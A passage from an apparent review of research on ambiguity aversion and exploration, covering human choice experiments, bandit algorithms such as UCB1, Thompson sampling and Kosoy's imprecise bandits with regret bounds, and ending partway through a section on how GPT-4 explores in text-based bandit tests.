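People who overlook the chance to learn from a choice may notice it when an experimenter asks them to value it. Trautmann and Zeckhauser offered 43 students a bet on a bag of four marbles with an unknown mix. The students could bet immediately for a €20 prize, or draw one marble first and then bet for a smaller prize. Seeing a marble raises the chance of winning from 50 to 61.7 per cent, so a student who cares only about her expected payoff should choose to draw first if the smaller prize is above €16.20.

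The lowest amount the students would accept averaged €14.08, so on average they overpaid for the sample. Fifteen would accept less than €14, and their average was €9.07. At that price, even if the sample had guaranteed a win, they would have been better off betting without it. Eight of these fifteen also planned to ignore the marble or bet against its colour.

Anderson's low indices and high prices could have the same origin. People may miss the information in an arm they are playing and overvalue information that someone offers to sell them, without being averse to ambiguity. His design does not rule this out. (Trautmann and Zeckhauser warn that their own pricing method is hard to understand, which might explain part of the overpayment.)

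Engle-Warnick and Laszlo (2016), in *Learning-by-Doing in an Ambiguous Environment*, measured ambiguity aversion and risk aversion separately. In each of five choices, participants in Montreal could gamble on a bag with an unknown mix of chips or pay 50 cents to take the same gamble on an evenly mixed bag. Their ambiguity aversion score was the number of times they paid. Their risk aversion score came from choices between safer and riskier gambles with known odds.

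About a month later, 72 of the participants came back to play a game of 25 rounds. They started with a poor technology and had to decide when to switch permanently to a better one. A computer gradually learned how to use both, so participants did not have to do Bayesian updating themselves. Those who switched in round 8 could expect about $20 and those who never switched about $9, but participants did not know how their earnings depended on when they switched. They could pay 50 cents to play a practice game.

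Participants who were more ambiguity-averse bought more practice. Each extra point on the ambiguity score reduced the probability of practising once or not at all by about 7 percentage points and raised the probability of practising twice by 4. In Engle-Warnick and Laszlo's regression, risk aversion had an effect of similar size in the opposite direction, with each extra safe choice raising the probability of practising once or not at all by about 8 points. They write in their abstract, however, that risk preferences did not predict behaviour.

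This result does not contradict the theorems about safe arms, because participants risked only the fee in a practice game. It is closer to Anderson's finding about the price of information. But the ambiguity score counts how often someone pays 50 cents to reduce uncertainty, and buying practice also does that. A participant who did not mind spending 50 cents would have had a high ambiguity score and bought more practice. Ambiguity aversion had no significant effect on earnings, and the few people who practised four times earned less than those who never practised.

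### Watching a signal at a cost

In *Learning under Ambiguity when Information Acquisition is Costly*, Georgalos and Hey (2019) ran an experiment based on Epstein and Ji's model with 114 people in York. In each of 20 rounds, participants could win £10 by guessing the colour of a token from one of two bags. One bag held 50 red and 50 blue tokens. The other held 65 of one colour and 35 of the other, or 80 and 20 in some groups, and participants did not know which colour was more common. Before betting, they could watch a noisy signal of the answer for up to a minute, at a cost of 2 or 4 pence per second.

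The model predicts that only very ambiguity-averse people bet on the even bag without watching the signal, and that nobody else bets on the even bag. Participants watched the signal in 64 per cent of rounds and bet on the even bag in 74 per cent of the rest. Georgalos and Hey classify 14 participants as extremely ambiguity-averse because they rarely watched and mostly chose the even bag when they did not.

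That classification depends on the model, since Georgalos and Hey did not measure ambiguity aversion separately. A participant who found the signal tedious or thought she could not read it would also have skipped it. Without the signal, both bags offer an even chance of winning, so the slightest preference for the even bag would have decided her bet.

Contrary to the model, participants also bet on the even bag in 14 per cent of the rounds in which they watched. They did so more than twice as often with the 65–35 bag as with the 80–20 bag. Georgalos and Hey suggest that these participants may have seen only noise.

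The cost of watching also had mixed effects. With the 80–20 bag, people watched for 18 seconds on average at the lower cost and 14 seconds at the higher one, as the model predicts. With the 65–35 bag, they watched longer at the higher cost, for 15 seconds compared with 10 at the lower one.

Georgalos and Hey then estimated which of two models better described each participant who had watched and bet on the unequal bag at least once. An ambiguity-neutral Bayesian model fitted 47 per cent of them better, and Epstein and Ji's model fitted the other 53 per cent better. In the later version of the study (*Learning under Ambiguity when Information Acquisition is Costly*), Forster, Georgalos and Hey conclude that people's choices agree with the predictions of Epstein and Ji's model.

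### Turning down free information

People sometimes refuse information even when they would earn more by accepting it. *A Test of Information Aversion* (Kops and Pasichnichenko, 2020) showed this with 115 people in Heidelberg and two urns of 21 balls each. Five balls were green and marked 1, five were blue and marked 2, and the other eleven were either green and marked 3 or blue and marked 4, in unknown proportion. Participants bet on "1 or 2" or on "3 or 4", and received €10 if they were right and €4 if not. The odds of both bets are known, since "3 or 4" wins with probability 11/21 however the eleven balls are divided.

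They then made the same choice for a ball from the second urn, but this time they knew its colour and every payoff was 50 cents higher. Finally, they decided which of their two bets to keep. A participant who wanted the extra 50 cents could have taken the second bet and ignored the colour.

Learning the colour makes the bet ambiguous. If the ball is green, it must be a 1 or a 3, and the chance that it is a 3 depends on how many of the eleven balls are green. As with the "black or yellow" ticket, learning the colour removes a hedge. If a maxmin participant thinks that between four and seven of the eleven balls are marked 3, she would need 48 cents to make up for knowing the colour. With a slightly wider range, the 50 cents would no longer be enough.

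In all, 62 per cent of participants gave up the extra money. The share was 77 per cent among those whom Kops and Pasichnichenko classified as ambiguity-averse and 54 per cent among the ambiguity-neutral, who should have had no reason to refuse. More than half of the people who refused were not ambiguity-averse by this measure, though some of them may have been misclassified, because the measure consisted of only two choices. The published version of the study, *Testing Negative Value of Information and Ambiguity Aversion*, concludes more narrowly that information can have a negative value when it prevents hedging against ambiguity.

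Shishkin and Ortoleva found less evidence of this effect when they tested dilation with their possibly misleading computer message. Of the 89 Princeton students in their analysis, 35 were ambiguity-averse. If these students had updated prior by prior, all of them would have valued the bet less after either message. Only 31 per cent did, while 57 per cent valued it the same as before. The more averse among them were no more likely to change their valuation. Ambiguity-seeking students mostly valued the bet more after a message, as the theory predicts.

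Some students turned down extra winnings to avoid the message, but this had little to do with ambiguity aversion. Among ambiguity-averse students, 37 per cent did so, compared with 43 per cent of ambiguity-neutral students. Shishkin and Ortoleva suggest that ambiguity-averse people may stick to the plan that looked best before the message, as under Hanany and Klibanoff's updating rule, or may choose to ignore messages that could only make them worse off. In either case, information of doubtful reliability would deter them less than maxmin models with prior-by-prior updating predict.

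### Wanting information that lowers earnings

Jamison and Karlan (2008), in *When Curiosity Kills the Profits*, studied information that people would be better off without. They recruited 124 people in Berkeley and first asked them Ellsberg-type questions. Most then stayed to bid in ten auctions, each against one opponent. The higher bidder won an object and paid her bid.

Participants could say whether they preferred auctions in which both bidders knew both valuations or auctions in which each knew only her own. Shared information leads to higher bids. If two bidders know that an object is worth 50 to each of them, each has to bid about 50 to win, and neither earns anything. Average profits were 5.91 with shared information and 8.04 without it.

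Even so, 72 of 105 bidders preferred shared information in Jamison and Karlan's table of results, although they write in the text that about half did. Ambiguity-averse bidders were more likely to prefer it (correlation 0.23) and willing to pay more for it. So were people who bid in round numbers, and Jamison and Karlan wonder whether ambiguity aversion is partly a dislike of having to think. Bidders did not see the results of earlier rounds, so they could not discover that the information was costing them money.

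Ambiguity-averse people therefore tended to want more information in Montreal and Berkeley and less in Heidelberg. A practice game in Montreal made the payoffs less uncertain, and a bidder in Berkeley who knew her opponent's valuation had less to guess. In Heidelberg, knowing the colour turned a bet with known odds into one with unknown odds. In all three cases, ambiguity-averse people tended to prefer the less ambiguous situation, whether or not it paid better.

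### How sampling changes attitudes

In *Learning under ambiguity*, Abdellaoui, Hill and colleagues (2025) found that a person's attitude to ambiguity changes as she learns, although most models assume that it stays the same. Participants saw varying numbers of draws from an urn and then bet on an event whose probability depended on the urn's unknown share of winning chips. The experimenters asked for each participant's beliefs and her matching probability, the known chance of winning that she considered as good as the ambiguous bet. Comparing the two separates ambiguity aversion from pessimism.

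The draws made people's attitudes to ambiguity more neutral. In small samples, this shift affected their preferences about as much as their departures from Bayes' rule did. Ert and Trautmann (2014) had earlier reported in *Sampling Experience Reverses Preferences for Ambiguity* that sampling can reverse the usual preference for known odds.

If results from the ambiguity-averse doctor's own patients have the same effect, her φ becomes straighter with each patient who gets the new treatment. She would be less likely to give up on it early than a model with a fixed φ predicts. But she would still be as reluctant to try it on the first patient, and if she never did, her attitude would not change. In Abdellaoui and colleagues' experiment, people saw the draws before they bet, so they did not have to overcome that reluctance.

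How people update their beliefs also affects which theory applies to them. Bland and Rosokha (2021), in *Learning Under Uncertainty with Multiple Priors*, compared learning about an ambiguous process with learning about a two-stage lottery. Most participants fitted a single-prior Bayesian model in both cases. The next largest group were Bayesian about the lottery but used several priors under ambiguity. Models in which the learner updates a set of priors therefore seem to describe a minority of people.

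### When people choose the unknown option

An *exploration bonus* is the extra value a learner gives an option because its result will be informative. In Trautmann and Zeckhauser's task with ten chips and two bets, an ambiguity-neutral student should prefer the unknown bag unless the known one wins more than 52.3 per cent of the time, so her bonus should be 2.3 percentage points. It should be 6 points with four chips and 25 points with the two marbles of one colour. Most students chose the unknown bag when this bonus was 25 points, but not when it was smaller.

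Participants in Anderson's first experiment gave some weight to information but not enough, so they also seem to have had a bonus that was positive but too small. People who behave like this will explore when the benefit is large and obvious but miss many smaller opportunities.

But people sometimes choose an uncertain option for reasons other than exploration. Trautmann and Zeckhauser describe an experiment by Catrin Rode and colleagues in which people had to draw a minimum number of red balls. When the minimum was high, they rightly preferred the unknown urn, because the known urn gave them little chance of reaching it. In another experiment, by Hsin-Hsien Liu and Andrew Colman, people chose between a known urn and an unknown urn with a larger prize. They preferred the known urn for a single bet and the unknown urn when they were going to bet a hundred times. The experimenters refilled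 the urn before every bet, so people could not use one result to predict the next.

Measuring an exploration bonus requires comparing choices whose results will be useful later with otherwise identical choices whose results will not. In Trautmann and Zeckhauser's first experiment, which allows this comparison, 23 per cent of the students who bet once chose the unknown bag, as did 34 per cent of those who bet twice. The difference is consistent with a positive bonus, but it could easily be due to chance, since only 31 students bet once and 68 bet twice.

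The York experiment has a similar problem. In the group with the 65–35 bag and the lower cost, participants who skipped the signal bet on the unequal bag 48 per cent of the time. Georgalos and Hey think this could be ambiguity seeking. But both bags gave these participants the same chance of winning, so indifferent participants would have chosen the unequal one about as often.

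## Optimistic algorithms and what regret bounds show

Exploration bonuses are hard to measure in people, but many learning algorithms include one as an explicit term in a formula. These algorithms favour options with unknown payoffs, whereas an ambiguity-averse person tends to avoid them. Computer scientists use such algorithms because they can prove that the losses stay small in the long run.

They measure those losses as *regret*, the payoff lost compared with always choosing the truly best arm. Let Δ<sub>j</sub> be the amount by which arm *j*'s average payoff falls short of the best arm's, and *T<sub>j</sub>(n)* the number of times the learner plays arm *j* in *n* rounds. The expected regret is then

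$$R_n = \sum_j \Delta_j\, \mathbb{E}[T_j(n)]$$

Suppose one treatment cures 60 per cent of patients and another cures 50 per cent. If a doctor gives the second treatment to 30 patients, her regret is 3 cures, regardless of how many of them actually recover. This calculation uses the true cure rates and no prior. A regret bound has to hold whatever those rates are, rather than on average over the rates a Bayesian doctor thinks possible.

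### From a confidence interval to a bonus

An upper confidence bound (UCB) is an arm's average payoff so far plus a bonus that shrinks as the arm is tried more. The best-known rule that uses these bounds is UCB1, which Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002) introduced in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*. UCB1 assumes that all payoffs lie between 0 and 1.

The bonus comes from a standard inequality about averages, the Chernoff–Hoeffding bound. Suppose the learner has played an arm *s* times and observed an average of x̄. The probability that x̄ is more than ε below the arm's true average μ is at most

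$$e^{-2s\varepsilon^2}$$

The designer now has to decide how often the learner may be wrong. UCB1 allows a probability of *t*<sup>−4</sup> after *t* rounds, which is small enough that the errors add up to a fixed amount however long the problem lasts. Setting the two expressions equal and solving for ε gives the bonus:

$$\mu \;\le\; \bar x + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln t}{s}} \qquad \text{with probability at least } 1 - t^{-4}$$

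UCB1 plays every arm once and then always picks the arm with the highest upper bound, which is the arm's average reward plus a bonus that is larger for arms it has played less often. Suppose that after 100 rounds it has played one arm 90 times with an average reward of 0.5, and another 10 times with an average of 0.3. The bonuses are 0.32 and 0.96, so the bounds are 0.82 and 1.26, and UCB1 plays the second arm.

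*Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) explains that an arm's bound can be high because its average is high, so it is probably a good arm, or because the learner has seldom tried it. Both are reasons to play it. The size of the bonus is partly a matter of choice. The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) uses 3/2 instead of 2 under the square root, which makes the bonus 13 per cent smaller.

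### Why optimism corrects itself

A learner who overrates an arm will play it and lower her estimate when she sees the results, but she may never play an arm she underrates, and so never correct the mistake. As Auer and Ortner put it, a learner who exploits the best arm so far takes the risk that she is currently underestimating a better one.

*Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) argues for optimism on the grounds that the learner gains either way. If her optimistic estimate is accurate, she is playing the best arm. If it is too high, the results shrink the arm's confidence interval substantially, which cannot happen very often because the interval has a limited size.

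The bonus also rises slowly while an arm goes unplayed, because *t* grows and *s* does not, so UCB1 eventually returns to every arm. In Battigalli and colleagues' model with one ambiguous action, by contrast, neither the averse nor the neutral learner returns to the unknown arm after leaving it.

Auer and colleagues' proof turns this into a number. After the first plays, UCB1 picks an inferior arm only if the best arm's average is unusually low, the inferior arm's average is unusually high, or the inferior arm's bonus is still more than half the gap Δ between them. The first two are rare by construction. The third is impossible once the learner has played the inferior arm 8 ln *n*/Δ² times. Since each of these plays costs Δ, the total is about 8 ln *n*/Δ, and the full bound is

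$$R_n \;\le\; \sum_{j:\,\Delta_j>0} \frac{8\ln n}{\Delta_j} \;+\; \left(1+\frac{\pi^2}{3}\right)\sum_j \Delta_j$$

### A known arm paying 0.5

Suppose a known arm pays 0.5 and an unknown arm has a true average of 0.6. A cautious learner could rank arms by their *lower* confidence bounds, the average minus the bonus. Before any trial, the lowest possible average for the unknown arm is 0, so she never plays it and earns 0.1 less per round, on average, than she could. Her expected total loss is 1,000 after 10,000 rounds and 10,000 after 100,000.

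A few forced trials would not change her mind. If she had to play the unknown arm 1,000 times and it averaged exactly 0.6, its lower bound would still be only 0.48. She would need about 1,460 such plays before she chose to continue.

With the same gap of 0.1, UCB1's expected regret is at most 737 after 10,000 rounds and 921 after 100,000. The additional 90,000 rounds raise this bound by 184, but they add 9,000 to the cautious learner's loss.

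The constants make the guarantee much less useful for shorter problems. After 1,000 rounds the bound is 553, although nobody can lose more than 100 in that time. The bound falls below the maximum possible loss only after about 7,100 rounds. A smaller gap makes the bound looser, because Δ is in the denominator. With a gap of 0.01, the bound after 10,000 rounds is over 7,000, while the maximum possible loss is 100.

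Much of this comes from the proof and from treating both arms as unknown. An optimistic learner who knows that the first arm pays 0.5 can omit the bonus for that arm and play the second arm whenever the second arm's upper bound is at least 0.5. The table shows roughly how much each learner loses.

| True average of the unknown arm | Rounds | Loss with the lower bound | Loss with the upper bound |
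|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 10,000 | 1,000 | less than 0.1 |
| 0.6 | 100,000 | 10,000 | less than 0.1 |
| 0.4 | 10,000 | 0 | about 180 |
| 0.4 | 100,000 | 0 | about 230 |

Caution is the better policy if the unknown arm is worse, but the optimistic learner's losses then level off. She plays the bad arm about 1,800 times in the first 10,000 rounds and fewer than 500 times in the next 90,000. If the unknown arm is better, the cautious learner's losses never level off.

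### How much exploration is necessary

Tze Leung Lai and Herbert Robbins showed in 1985 that no rule can do better than logarithmic regret if it is to perform well whatever the payoffs are. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi (2012) prove a version for arms that pay 0 or 1 in their survey *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems*. In the long run, a learner must play an inferior arm with average *p*, when the best arm has average *q*, at least about this many times:

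$$\frac{\ln n}{\mathrm{kl}(p,q)}, \qquad \mathrm{kl}(p,q) = (1-p)\,\big[\ln(1-p)-\ln(1-q)\big] + p\,\big[\ln p-\ln q\big]$$

The quantity kl measures how easily data can distinguish the two averages. For averages of 0.5 and 0.6, it is 0.0204. The formula gives 451 plays of the worse arm in 10,000 rounds and 564 in 100,000, or a regret of 45 and 56. The theorem applies in the limit of very long problems, so these figures are only a guide. UCB1's upper bound on regret is about sixteen times as high. Auer and colleagues remove most of this difference with a more complicated rule, and Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi describe another, KL-UCB, that removes all of it for arms of this kind.

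The number comes from the need to avoid giving up on an arm that is actually the best. Suppose the second arm has paid off in about half of *s* plays. If its true average were slightly above 0.6, it would be the best arm, and results this poor would have a probability of roughly *e*<sup>−*s*·kl</sup>. A learner who then gave up on it would earn less than she could have in nearly all the remaining rounds. To keep the expected loss from this mistake small, she has to reduce its probability to about 1/*n*, which takes ln *n*/kl plays.

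The theorem applies only to rules that play inferior arms rarely in *every* environment. The learner who ranks arms by their lower bounds does not meet this condition, so she can explore less than the theorem requires. A learner who follows the Gittins index with a fixed discount factor does not meet it either, because she may abandon the best arm for good. Lai and Robbins therefore established how much a learner must explore to do well in every environment, but an impatient learner may have no reason to pursue that goal.

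### The best model and the worst model

Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi describe optimism as a procedure with three steps. The learner lists the environments that are plausible given the data, finds the most favourable one, and does what would be best in it. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise has the agent act as if the environment were as close to the best case as past observations allow. Written next to maxmin expected utility, the rule differs in a single operation:

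$$\text{optimism: } \max_a \max_{\theta\in C_t} R(a,\theta) \qquad\qquad \text{maxmin: } \max_a \min_{\theta\in C} R(a,\theta)$$

Here *R(a,θ)* is again the expected payoff of action *a* under model *θ*. The set *C<sub>t</sub>* contains the models that the data have not yet ruled out at a chosen confidence level, so its width depends on the data and that level. The maxmin set also reflects how cautious the agent is.

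The first formula resembles a preference for ambiguity, but its justification is different. An ambiguity-seeking person would choose Ellsberg's unknown urn for a single bet. The designer of an optimistic algorithm has no reason to want that, because there are no later bets for the result to inform. UCB1 would favour the unknown urn anyway, because its bonus does not depend on how many rounds are left. In the example with 100 rounds, the less familiar arm would get its bonus of 0.96 even if the next round were the last, whereas the exactly optimal premium for the last patient is zero in the tables of Villar and colleagues.

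### Minimax regret

Whether people who want protection from the worst case should be cautious or optimistic depends on how the worst case is defined. Auster and Che's searcher uses *minimax regret*, which guards against the worst case by keeping the largest possible regret small.

In a single choice between a known payoff of 0.5 and an unknown payoff between 0 and 1, a maxmin agent takes the 0.5. An agent who minimises her largest regret faces a possible regret of 0.5 either way, since the unknown option might yield 1 if she leaves it or 0 if she takes it. She reduces her largest expected regret to 0.25 by tossing a coin to decide.

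With many rounds, she also learns from trying the unknown arm whether to continue with it. If she never tries it in 10,000 rounds, her regret could be 5,000. An optimistic learner who knows the safe arm's mean reward does worst when the unknown arm's mean is about 0.04 lower, a difference that takes most of the 10,000 rounds to detect, but even then her regret is only about 430. Over 100,000 rounds, the worst-case regret is 50,000 for never trying the unknown arm and about 1,500 for the optimistic learner. Someone who wants the best guarantee against regret therefore has to explore.

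Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi show that, with *K* unknown arms and *n* rounds, no rule can guarantee regret below a constant multiple of √(*nK*), and that MOSS, a modified UCB rule, achieves this rate. Ordinary UCB comes within a logarithmic factor of it, which *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) also states. Under both rules, the largest possible regret per round therefore shrinks towards zero as *n* grows.

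A learner still has to explore even if an opponent sets the payoffs. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi imagine a rigged casino whose owner decides in every round what each machine will pay. The owner can make any predictable gambler lose at least half a unit per round compared with the best machine. Exp3, a rule that chooses at random but gives more weight to machines that have done well, keeps the expected regret below √(2*nK* ln *K*) after *n* rounds with *K* machines. For two machines, that is 167 after 10,000 rounds and 527 after 100,000. Exp3's bound is lower than UCB1's for a gap of 0.1 until about round 380,000.

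Maxmin and minimax regret thus lead to opposite choices about the same unknown arm, because a maxmin agent does not count a missed opportunity as a loss.

### Thompson sampling

An algorithm can also achieve low regret without optimism. The oldest bandit algorithm, which William Thompson proposed in 1933 for choosing between medical treatments, has no bonus. Before treating each patient, the learner randomly draws a cure rate for each treatment from her current beliefs about it, then uses the treatment with the highest draw.

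Suppose the old treatment cures 55 per cent and she initially considers every cure rate for the new one equally likely. Her draw for the new treatment has a 45 per cent chance of exceeding 0.55, so she has a 45 per cent chance of trying it on the first patient. That chance falls to 39 per cent after 3 cures in 6 patients, about 22 per cent after 30 in 60, and below 1 per cent after 300 in 600. She explores because her beliefs are spread out, so she gradually stops as they narrow. Low draws are as likely as high ones in these examples, so she is neither optimistic nor pessimistic.

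Proofs that Thompson sampling works came only eight decades later. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi report that Shipra Agrawal and Navin Goyal proved the first logarithmic regret bound for it in 2012, and that Emilie Kaufmann and colleagues then showed that it attains essentially the same regret as UCB. The prior still matters, because a doctor who was certain from the start that the new treatment cured fewer than 55 per cent of patients would never draw a higher rate and so would never try it.

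An even simpler rule, ε-greedy, plays the arm with the best average most of the time and a random arm with probability ε. If ε is constant, regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds, but if ε falls at the right rate, regret grows only logarithmically. Auer and colleagues compared such rules on seven problems with two or ten arms, over 100,000 plays each. A well-tuned ε-greedy rule was almost always the best, though its performance fell quickly when the tuning was wrong. Like UCB1, these rules keep trying neglected arms. An optimistic bonus is one way to do that, and it needs little tuning.

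### A maxmin goal and an optimistic learner

A learner can also be cautious about some things and optimistic about others. In Kosoy's *imprecise bandits*, each arm has a set of payoff distributions instead of one, and the learner does not know which set belongs to which arm. Even if she knew, she could not predict which distribution in the set would apply next, because it can change arbitrarily from round to round, as if an opponent were choosing it.

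In one of Kosoy's examples, a doctor sets the doses of several drugs each month for a patient with three symptoms, A, B and C. The chance of symptom A depends on the doses and on a fixed trait of the patient, which the doctor can learn. The chance of C, given the other two, also depends on fixed traits. Symptom B follows no pattern that anyone understands, so the doctor plans for the worst.

Kosoy measures regret against the best payoff that the learner could guarantee if she knew the sets:

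$$R_N = N\cdot\max_x \min_{\zeta\in H(x)} \mathbb{E}_{\zeta}[r] \;-\; \min_{\text{nature}}\, \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{n=1}^{N} r_n\right]$$

*H(x)* is the true set for arm *x*, and *r* is the payoff. The benchmark is maxmin expected utility, but the learner still has to find out which arm achieves it. Kosoy's algorithm (IUCB) searches for that arm optimistically. It keeps a list of the hypotheses that fit the data, picks the one with the highest maxmin value, and plays that hypothesis's best arm until it has enough evidence to shorten the list.

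A simplified version of the medical example shows how a learner can combine caution with optimism. A month counts as 1 if the drug relieves symptom A and B does not appear, 0.75 if it relieves A but B appears, and 0 otherwise. The new drug relieves A in either 80 or 20 per cent of months, depending on the patient. In the worst case B always appears, so the new drug is worth 0.60 under the good hypothesis (80 per cent) and 0.15 under the bad one (20 per cent). The old drug is known to be worth 0.50 in the worst case.

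A maxmin doctor who applies the worst case to everything compares 0.15 with 0.50 and stays with the old drug. A doctor using IUCB compares 0.60 with 0.50 and starts with the new one. If the new drug relieves A in only about 20 per cent of months, she rejects the good hypothesis and goes back to the old drug. If it relieves A in about 80 per cent, she continues with it. She never assumes in either case that B will be absent.

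Optimism is safe in the long run about things the learner can find out, such as the drug's effect on A, because the evidence corrects it. But she could not predict what B will do next month from any amount of evidence. Pourbabaee's agent is also cautious about something she cannot settle from experience, since she never becomes confident about the noise. However, she has ambiguity-averse preferences, whereas Kosoy's learner only has to do nearly as well as the maxmin benchmark.

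Kosoy proves that IUCB's regret grows roughly as √*N*, or as ln *N* when there is a large enough gap between hypotheses. The proof requires a linear structure that rules out many natural cases. In particular, regret is often high if the learner observes only her payoff and each hypothesis only limits the average payoff. In the medical example, the doctor can learn because she sees the symptoms separately.

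In *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, Appel and Kosoy (2025) extend this theory to a much wider class of problems, including ones where each decision is a plan of many steps. They justify the modest benchmark by noting that, for some of these problems, regret against the best action in hindsight must grow exponentially with the number of steps. A learner that meets the benchmark can still earn more than the worst-case payoff, because several hypotheses can be true at once. If the hypothesis class also contains the hypothesis that B never appears with the new drug, and this is true, a learner with low regret on every hypothesis must earn about 0.80 per month on average, not just 0.60.

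Neither paper covers how long the calculations take. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) identifies a special case in which a fast algorithm achieves regret of about √*T* over *T* rounds. It also shows that several small generalisations of this case are NP-hard, which means that no fast algorithm for them is known or expected.

They introduce it with a simpler algorithm whose optimism works in the opposite way to UCB1's. It starts with a set of average outcomes that is too small and enlarges the set when nature does something outside it. A small set is optimistic because the worst case looks better when the learner attributes fewer moves to nature. In each block of rounds, the algorithm plays the arm with the best worst case over the set, or an arm for which the set is still empty. If an arm has worse outcomes than the set allows, playing it reveals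 them. With blocks of about *T*<sup>2/3</sup> rounds, the regret grows roughly as *T*<sup>2/3</sup>.

### Reversing the sign of the bonus

A direct way to study ambiguity preference in an algorithm is to turn its bonus into a penalty. Kim and Takahashi (2018) did this in *Performance in Multi-Armed Bandit Tasks in Relation to Ambiguity-Preference*, using UCB1-tuned, a variant that Auer and colleagues had found to work better in practice than UCB1. It adjusts the bonus to how variable the arm's payoffs have been. The index of arm *j* after *n* plays, *n<sub>j</sub>* of them on that arm, is

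$$\bar x_j \pm \sqrt{\frac{\ln n}{n_j}\min\left\{\tfrac14, V_j\right\}}$$

where *V<sub>j</sub>* is an upper estimate of the variance. The plus sign gives the original algorithm, which Kim and Takahashi call ambiguity-preferring, and the minus sign gives their ambiguity-averse version. They also tested two algorithms that ignore variability and count as ambiguity-neutral: softmax, which chooses at random in favour of the better average, and a rule called tug-of-war.

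In the simulation, machine A always paid 1/3. Machine B's payoffs followed a normal distribution with a mean within 0.20 of A's payoff and a standard deviation between 0.05 and 0.30. Each run lasted 1,000 plays, and Kim and Takahashi averaged 1,000 runs for each combination of mean and standard deviation.

The ambiguity-preferring algorithm earned more than the averse one when B was the better machine. When B was worse, the averse algorithm earned more only at the lowest standard deviation. In both cases, as B's payoffs became more variable, the averse algorithm did much worse and the preferring one slightly better. The two neutral algorithms did best, though Kim and Takahashi had tuned a parameter of each to the problem.

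The formula explains why aversion failed to protect the learner from a bad machine. After one play of each machine, the two penalties are equal, so the algorithm picks whichever paid more. If B is worse by 0.10, the algorithm picks it at this point in 37 per cent of runs when the standard deviation is 0.30, but in only 2 per cent when it is 0.05. From then on, the penalty on the chosen machine tends to shrink, while the penalty on the neglected one grows, reaching 1.3 by the end of the run. The algorithm therefore seldom switches, even though the neglected machine may well be the safe one.

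Kim and Takahashi conclude that ambiguity aversion does not lead to efficient learning in repeated decisions. Their simulation is better evidence about penalties for unfamiliarity than about ambiguity aversion in the economists' sense. They use the standard deviation of B's payoffs to represent ambiguity, and concede that it may represent risk instead. Their averse algorithm also gives no weight to what it could learn, whereas Battigalli and colleagues' averse agents value learning and sometimes experiment for that reason.

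### When optimism is costly

Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi list several applications of bandit algorithms, including placing advertisements, routing data through networks and searching for moves in the game of Go. In all of these, a bad trial does little harm and the learner gets a great many trials. Optimism is less attractive when a bad trial does more harm or the learner gets fewer of them.

With a short horizon, a learner who explores gives up reward and has no time to benefit from what she learns. If the unknown arm yields 0.4 and the known one 0.5, the optimistic learner in the earlier table plays the worse arm almost without interruption for about the first 1,450 rounds. In a problem with 100 rounds, she would probably never leave it. In the original two-patient example, with an old treatment that cures 55 per cent, UCB1 gives each treatment to one patient and cures 1.05 patients on average.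 Thompson sampling cures 1.08. Both do worse than a doctor who refuses to experiment and uses the old treatment twice, which cures 1.10. The optimal plan cures 1.115.

Regret bounds also assume that the learner can recover from a bad result. Each payoff lies between 0 and 1, and a bad one does not affect what she can earn later. Suppose an optimistic doctor compares a treatment known to cure half of all patients with a new one that in fact cures nobody. Under the upper-bound rule, she gives the new treatment to 27 patients in a row before its bound falls below 0.5. Her regret is 13.5 cures, which is trivial over 100,000 patients, but few people would accept that loss if the uncured patients died.

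If a single trial can end the whole process, the logarithmic guarantee no longer applies. Suppose a learner has 10,000 rounds left and two arms, a known one that pays 0.5 per play and an unknown one with a one-in-a-thousand chance per play of ending everything. Playing the unknown arm 27 times lowers her expected future payoff by about 130. Optimism does not protect her, because the arm could plausibly be harmless until it ends the process, and by then the evidence is useless. Caution about the unknown arm is therefore justified even in terms of long-run payoff.

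The guarantees are also about averages. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi report that UCB's regret usually stays close to its expected value, but that the chance of a loss proportional to the number of rounds, *n*, falls only as a power of *n*, far more slowly than it could for a rule that knows the horizon in advance. Someone who cares about the worst run as well as the average may prefer a different rule.

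Very large sets of options cause another problem. UCB1 begins by playing every arm once, so with 10,000 arms and 10,000 rounds it would never play any arm twice. No other rule could guarantee much less regret, since the minimax bound √(*nK*) then equals the number of rounds. Auster and Che's searcher gives up for a similar reason when she faces too many boxes. AI models in training also have far more possible outputs than they could ever try.

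Learning remains possible if results from one arm are informative about others. If an arm's average payoff is a linear function of a few features, such as the doses of three drugs, the regret depends on the number of features, not arms. Kosoy's linear bandits can have infinitely many arms. But the learner then relies on the assumed structure to judge every arm she has not tried, and if that structure is wrong, she can underrate the best arm and never find out.

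## Exploration by language models in bandit tests

UCB1 explores because its formula includes an exploration bonus. A large language model has no such term, so experimenters have to infer from its choices whether it explores.

Researchers describe the bandit problem to the model in words. They typically tell it that it is in a room with five coloured buttons, that each button pays out at random, and that it should earn as much as possible. The model answers with a colour. A program then draws the payoff, adds it to the history, and sends the whole text back for the next round. The model's parameters stay fixed, so it can learn about the buttons only from the history in the prompt.

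Regret is the standard measure, but in short runs it depends heavily on luck. In *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?*, Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues (2024) therefore also counted the runs in which a model never chose the best arm in the second half. A model that has gone that long without choosing an arm is unlikely to return to it.

The clearest test of a model's attitude to unfamiliar arms would be to have it choose between two arms with the same average payoff, one tried often and the other seldom. Krishnamurthy and colleagues came close by counting how often a model picked the least-tried arm, but they did not hold the averages equal.

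### GPT-4 in 2024

In the main problem, the best of five arms paid off 60 per cent of the time and the others 40 per cent. The prompt included the number of rounds, which was 100. The table compares standard algorithms with GPT-4 (June 2023 version) prompted in three different ways. The greedy rule tries each arm once and then always picks the one with the highest average payoff so far.

| Player | Runs that dropped the best arm | Rounds spent on the arm with the highest average |
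|---|---|---|
| UCB | 2% | 76% |
| Thompson sampling | 1% | 62% |
| Greedy rule | 48% | 100% |
| GPT-4, given a list of all results | 50% | 52% |
| GPT-4, given counts and averages | 60% | 99% |
| GPT-4, given counts, averages, a hint to explore and reminders to reason | 0% | 69% |

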